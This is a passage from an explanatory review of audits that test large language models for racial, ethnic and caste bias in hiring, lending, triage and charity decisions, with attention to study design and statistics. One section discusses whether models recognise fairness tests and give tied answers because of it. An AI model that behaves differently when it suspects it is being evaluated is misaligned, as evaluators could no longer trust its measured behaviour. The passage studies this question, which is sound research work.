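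Removing languages from a résumé doesn't reliably hide the applicant's background either. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, gave all 620 Australian résumés the same language entry and varied only a section on community involvement, activities and interests. Models identified the intended background, such as Vietnamese or First Nations, about 76% of the time. That average includes explicit cues, which every model recognized. With the subtlest cues, the rate ranged from 9% to 69% across models.

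Yet Chen and Xiao found no detectable effect on the screening scores. Any general difference between minority and Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points out of 100. A model that can infer an applicant's background therefore does not necessarily score the applicant lower for it. Their yes-or-no test was less informative because most of the models shortlisted everyone.

These results may differ from the Singapore results partly because the studies used different measures. Tan and colleagues counted how often each group reached the highest score for a job, so a single point could decide who counted as a top candidate. The countries, models and résumé details also differed. An employer who deletes names should therefore test the effect of the remaining details by changing colleges, languages and activities as well as names, and check who makes the shortlist, not only whether the model can guess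 an applicant's background.

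## How much of the result comes from the test itself

Audits disagree about which groups a model favors partly because they use different cues, but also because they ask the model different questions. Some have the model judge applicants one at a time, while others have it compare them. Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*, argues that switching between the two can reverse the direction of a model's bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested that claim in hiring, lending and medical triage, using only names as the cue, and found no reversal.

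### Rating people and ranking them

Lukk wrote appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education and varied the name of the person asking. Fourteen models rated single appeals from 1 to 5, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among them. In the table, positive numbers mean the models favored the group over white claimants.

| Group | Rating, in points | Ranking, in positions |
|---|---|---|
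| Black | +0.09 | no clear effect |
| Hispanic | +0.06 | −0.044 (not quite significant) |
| Asian | +0.05 | −0.067 |

A penalty of 0.067 positions means losing one place in every 15 rankings. Only Asian claimants had both a significant advantage in ratings and a significant penalty in rankings, so the results don't show that minorities in general gain in one format and lose in the other.

The money task produced a larger contrast. When the appeals were identical except for names associated with different races, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When each person also had a different story, it split the money equally only 2% of the time, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, or about 5% of an equal share. Lukk concludes that obvious tests understate bias. However, these averages ignore the direction of each model's gap, so chance differences raise the average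 instead of canceling out. Different stories allow more of these chance differences, so part of the increase may be noise.

The idea that comparison brings out bias comes from psychology. Bai and colleagues used it in their decision test, in which GPT-4 wrote short profiles of two job candidates, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically white name. It then picked which candidate should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial job, and tended to pick the Black candidate for the secretarial job. Across eight models from 2023 and 2024, such decisions followed 19 of 21 stereotypes more often than chance.

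*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, also reports a test in which GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. The stereotype was much weaker in this test, and GPT-4 agreed 91% of the time that female students should study science. But it was still biased, accepting unfavorable assignments about 85% of the time for people from marginalized groups and 59% of the time for others.

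Like the job stalls in the German dialect study, the two-person version forces the model to choose, which can make a slight preference look large. GPT-4 also wrote the profiles, and may have given the two candidates different strengths before assigning the jobs. An employer who asks a model to rank finished résumés for a single job is giving it quite a different task.

### Three formats and a disguise

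Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5-397B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They took 12 invented profiles for each of the three fields from *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) and combined each profile with the 40 names Lukk had used. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision on it, and ranked applications in groups of four, with ties allowed.

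Some rankings showed the same application under four names, one for each race. Others disguised the test by combining four applications of different quality. To separate the effect of race from that of quality, the researchers rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at each level. A simplified version needs four prompts:

| Prompt | Strongest | Second | Third | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
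| 1 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
| 2 | Black | White | Asian | Hispanic |
| 3 | Hispanic | Asian | White | Black |
| 4 | Asian | Hispanic | Black | White |

A model that ranks only by quality gives every race an average position of 2.5. If a model instead moves the Black applicant in the first prompt down one place, the Black average becomes (3 + 1 + 4 + 3) / 4 = 2.75, a penalty of 0.25 positions compared with white applicants. This pattern can't be seen in any single prompt. The real design also rotated the order of the applications in the prompt.

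Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons, covering four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants), three fields and three formats. None was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, the callback rate was 0.2 percentage points lower for Black applicants than for white applicants, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points lower to 0.2 points higher. The main test, fixed in advance, compared the Black-white gap in hiring between ratings and disguised rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, but the interval ran from −0.15 to +0.17, wide enough to include a reversal as large as Lukk's.

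Black applicants' ratings were also 0.047 points higher than white applicants' in hiring and 0.045 points higher in lending. The lending difference is about three standard errors from zero, and chance alone would produce one at least that extreme in roughly one of every 400 tests. Across 36 independent tests, the chance of at least one such result would be about 8%. Correcting for multiple tests is therefore reasonable, but a small real preference for Black applicants would produce similar results.

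### When to believe a null result

An audit can find no discrimination because there is none or because the audit is too imprecise to detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran tried to distinguish between these possibilities in three ways.

Artificial disparities of known size were first added to the triage rankings to check whether the analysis recovered them. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, but neither could be distinguished from zero. The analysis can therefore detect large effects, but it can't reliably detect effects as small as those in dispute.

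The second check is the smallest effect that the audit would detect 80% of the time:

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × standard error

The standard error for the original hiring rankings was 0.090 positions, so the limit was about 0.25, nearly four times Lukk's penalty of 0.067. After seeing this result, the researchers increased the number of disguised hiring rankings to five times the original, which lowered the limit to 0.074.

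The third check, an equivalence test, reverses the usual burden of proof. Researchers choose a margin in advance and claim that the effect is smaller only if the whole 90% interval lies within it. Vohra and Ravikiran used the sizes of Lukk's effects as margins. For the enlarged set of hiring rankings, the interval is:

0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027 = −0.036 to +0.052

This lies within ±0.067, so the test rules out a gap as large as Lukk's. The table gives the results for Black applicants relative to white applicants.

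| Outcome | Smallest detectable effect | Margin | Limit of the 90% interval | Effect of that size ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, hiring | 0.064 points | 0.090 | 0.084 | yes |
| Ranking, hiring, original | 0.251 positions | 0.067 | 0.174 | no |
| Ranking, hiring, enlarged | 0.074 positions | 0.067 | 0.052 | yes |
| Ranking, lending | 0.132 positions | 0.067 | not reported | no |
| Ranking, triage | 0.232 positions | 0.067 | not reported | no |

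An important limitation of the successful ranking test is that it compares Black and white applicants but takes its margin from Lukk's penalty for Asian claimants. Lukk found no ranking penalty for Black claimants. For Asian applicants in hiring, the estimated difference between the two formats was close to zero, but its interval ran from −0.29 to +0.24 standard deviations. The clearest reversal Lukk reported therefore remains largely untested in hiring.

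The disguised rankings may also miss small preferences, because they mix strong and weak applications and a slight preference can change the order only when two applicants are close in quality. Lukk's disguised prompts, by contrast, used different stories that were meant to be about equally deserving. An and colleagues found that names mattered most for borderline applicants, and the September rankings may seldom have compared such applicants with each other. The artificial disparities don't address this problem if the researchers added them to rankings that the models had already produced.

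Vohra and Ravikiran also ran Lukk's original appeals on their five models, none of which Lukk had tested. They estimated a ranking penalty of 0.064 positions for Asian claimants and a rating advantage of 0.193 points for Black ones. Both effects are in the same direction as Lukk's, but neither was significant, and both directions would match by chance a quarter of the time. They suggest that something in the charity appeals may produce the reversal. Their rankings also allowed ties, while Lukk's did not, so forcing the models to choose may partly explain Lukk's results.

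### Ties and the recognition of audits

The models Lukk tested usually gave equal amounts to people whose appeals differed only in the name. One explanation is that the models recognized a fairness test and gave equal amounts because of it. Shafiei and colleagues suggested a similar explanation for the results with stated labels in their puzzle experiment. Lukk's evidence is that the models seldom gave equal amounts when the appeals differed in why the person needed help. But the reason someone needs help can be relevant to who should get it, while a name is not, so the models could have treated the two cases differently without recognizing a test.

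Vohra and Ravikiran used a better control. Some of their prompts showed applications from people of the same race and gender that were identical except for a hobby or neighborhood. In a new session, they showed each model its earlier prompt and asked what the prompt had been for, once as a multiple-choice question and once as an open-ended one.

| Ranking prompt | Tied | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Called a fairness test, own words |
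|---|---|---|---|
| Same application, race varied | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Same application, hobby or neighborhood varied | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Different applications, race varied | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Different applications, race not varied | 0% | 74% | 5% |

The models tied all the otherwise identical applications, even when they differed in something unrelated to race, so a tie is no evidence that a model is hiding a racial preference. A tie may simply be the right answer. The experiment can't show whether recognizing a test also encourages ties, because the models recognized nearly all of these prompts as tests. Researchers could separate the two explanations by using applications with equal qualifications but different wording.

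The multiple-choice question greatly exaggerates how often models recognize a fairness test. When asked it, models labeled 74% of the prompts in the last row as fairness tests, although race did not vary in them. When they answered in their own words, models almost never described the disguised rankings as fairness tests, and they never described prompts with a single application that way. That is reassuring for the many audits that show applicants one at a time. But a model's answer in a later session doesn't reveal what influenced its original decision, and the researchers classified the answers with a simple keyword search that they did not validate.

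### Order, wording and arithmetic

The first applicant in a list gained 0.11 positions on average, or about one place in every nine rankings. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, and the largest demographic effect in the same rankings was 0.049. The difference between the two was not significant, so the title's claim that the audit "decides the verdict" is too strong. Still, an auditor who always listed white applicants first could mistake the effect of order for racial bias. An employer who lists applicants alphabetically could put those named Washington or Williams at a real disadvantage to those named Chen or Garcia.

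Position can matter far more in other models, and in the opposite direction. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four open-weight models pairs of invented résumés in which one candidate was clearly better qualified. All four chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, chose it less than half the time when it came first. When the models scored résumés individually under Indian surnames associated with different castes, the surname had no significant overall effect.

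A mistake in the September audit shows how a test can create a bias. The schedule for pairing names with applications gave the Black names weaker applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the rating instruction, applications with Black names scored 3.01 on average and those with white names 3.43. The same two sets of applications had scored 2.96 and 3.39 with the original wording. After the researchers corrected for the uneven pairing, the new wording had no detectable effect on the racial gap.

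The calculation can also exaggerate differences between groups. Auditors sometimes compare the spread across several groups, from highest to lowest, with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. If the noise follows a normal curve, two runs differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, but the highest and lowest of six results differ by 2.53. The spread across six groups will therefore average about 2.25 times the difference between two runs, even if the model treats all six identically. Morla and colleagues report that they made this mistake in an early draft, where they took a ratio of about 2.4 for a substantial disparity.

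### Does the null conflict with larger audits?

In the 14-model audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, nine models significantly favored Black names, by about 0.4 to 3 percentage points. The September audit's interval for the callback gap has an upper limit of +0.2, which seems to exclude even the smallest of these gaps.

That interval is less informative than it looks. Each model made 480 yes-or-no hiring decisions, a quarter of them about Black applicants and a quarter about white ones. Across five models, that is 600 decisions per group, so a gap of 0.2 points is a single decision. The models seem to have given almost every profile the same answer whatever the name. There were only 12 profiles, and few may have been borderline enough for the name to change the answer.

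Qwen3.5-397B, the only model in both audits, gave the two applicants different answers in only 5.6% of pairs in the 14-model audit. If 5.6% of profiles are borderline, a random set of 12 will contain none about half the time (0.944¹² ≈ 0.50). Vohra and Ravikiran found that removing any one profile hardly changed their main results, but that check can't show how the models would treat profiles outside the set.

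Ratings can register a preference too small to change a yes to a no, and the audits agree better when ratings are used. When a model accepts about half of all applicants, a gap of 1 percentage point equals about 0.02 standard deviations. The September audit's rating advantage for Black applicants in hiring was 0.04 standard deviations, well within the range of the 14-model audit. Qwen also favored Black applicants in both audits, though the September result was borderline.

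Morla and colleagues found effects in a similar direction with the same hiring profiles and 12 more. They tested three Anthropic models and Llama 3.1 8B and repeated each request. In the four hiring tests that remained significant after correction, white men had the lowest average score, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest-scoring group on a 100-point scale. Ul Haq and colleagues also detected small name effects in JEV, whose scores vary little between runs.

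The prompts differed as well. Those in the 14-model audit assigned each model the role of hiring manager and named the firm and the job, while those in the September audit stated only that an application was under review. Karvonen and Marks found that gaps that were small with plain prompts could exceed 10 points once the prompt described a particular employer, so a null result with a minimal prompt may not hold in a working system. Vohra and Ravikiran did test one realistic feature by having the models submit decisions through a software function. The callback gap was then +1.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +4.2, which includes every gap in favor of Black names that the 14-model audit found.
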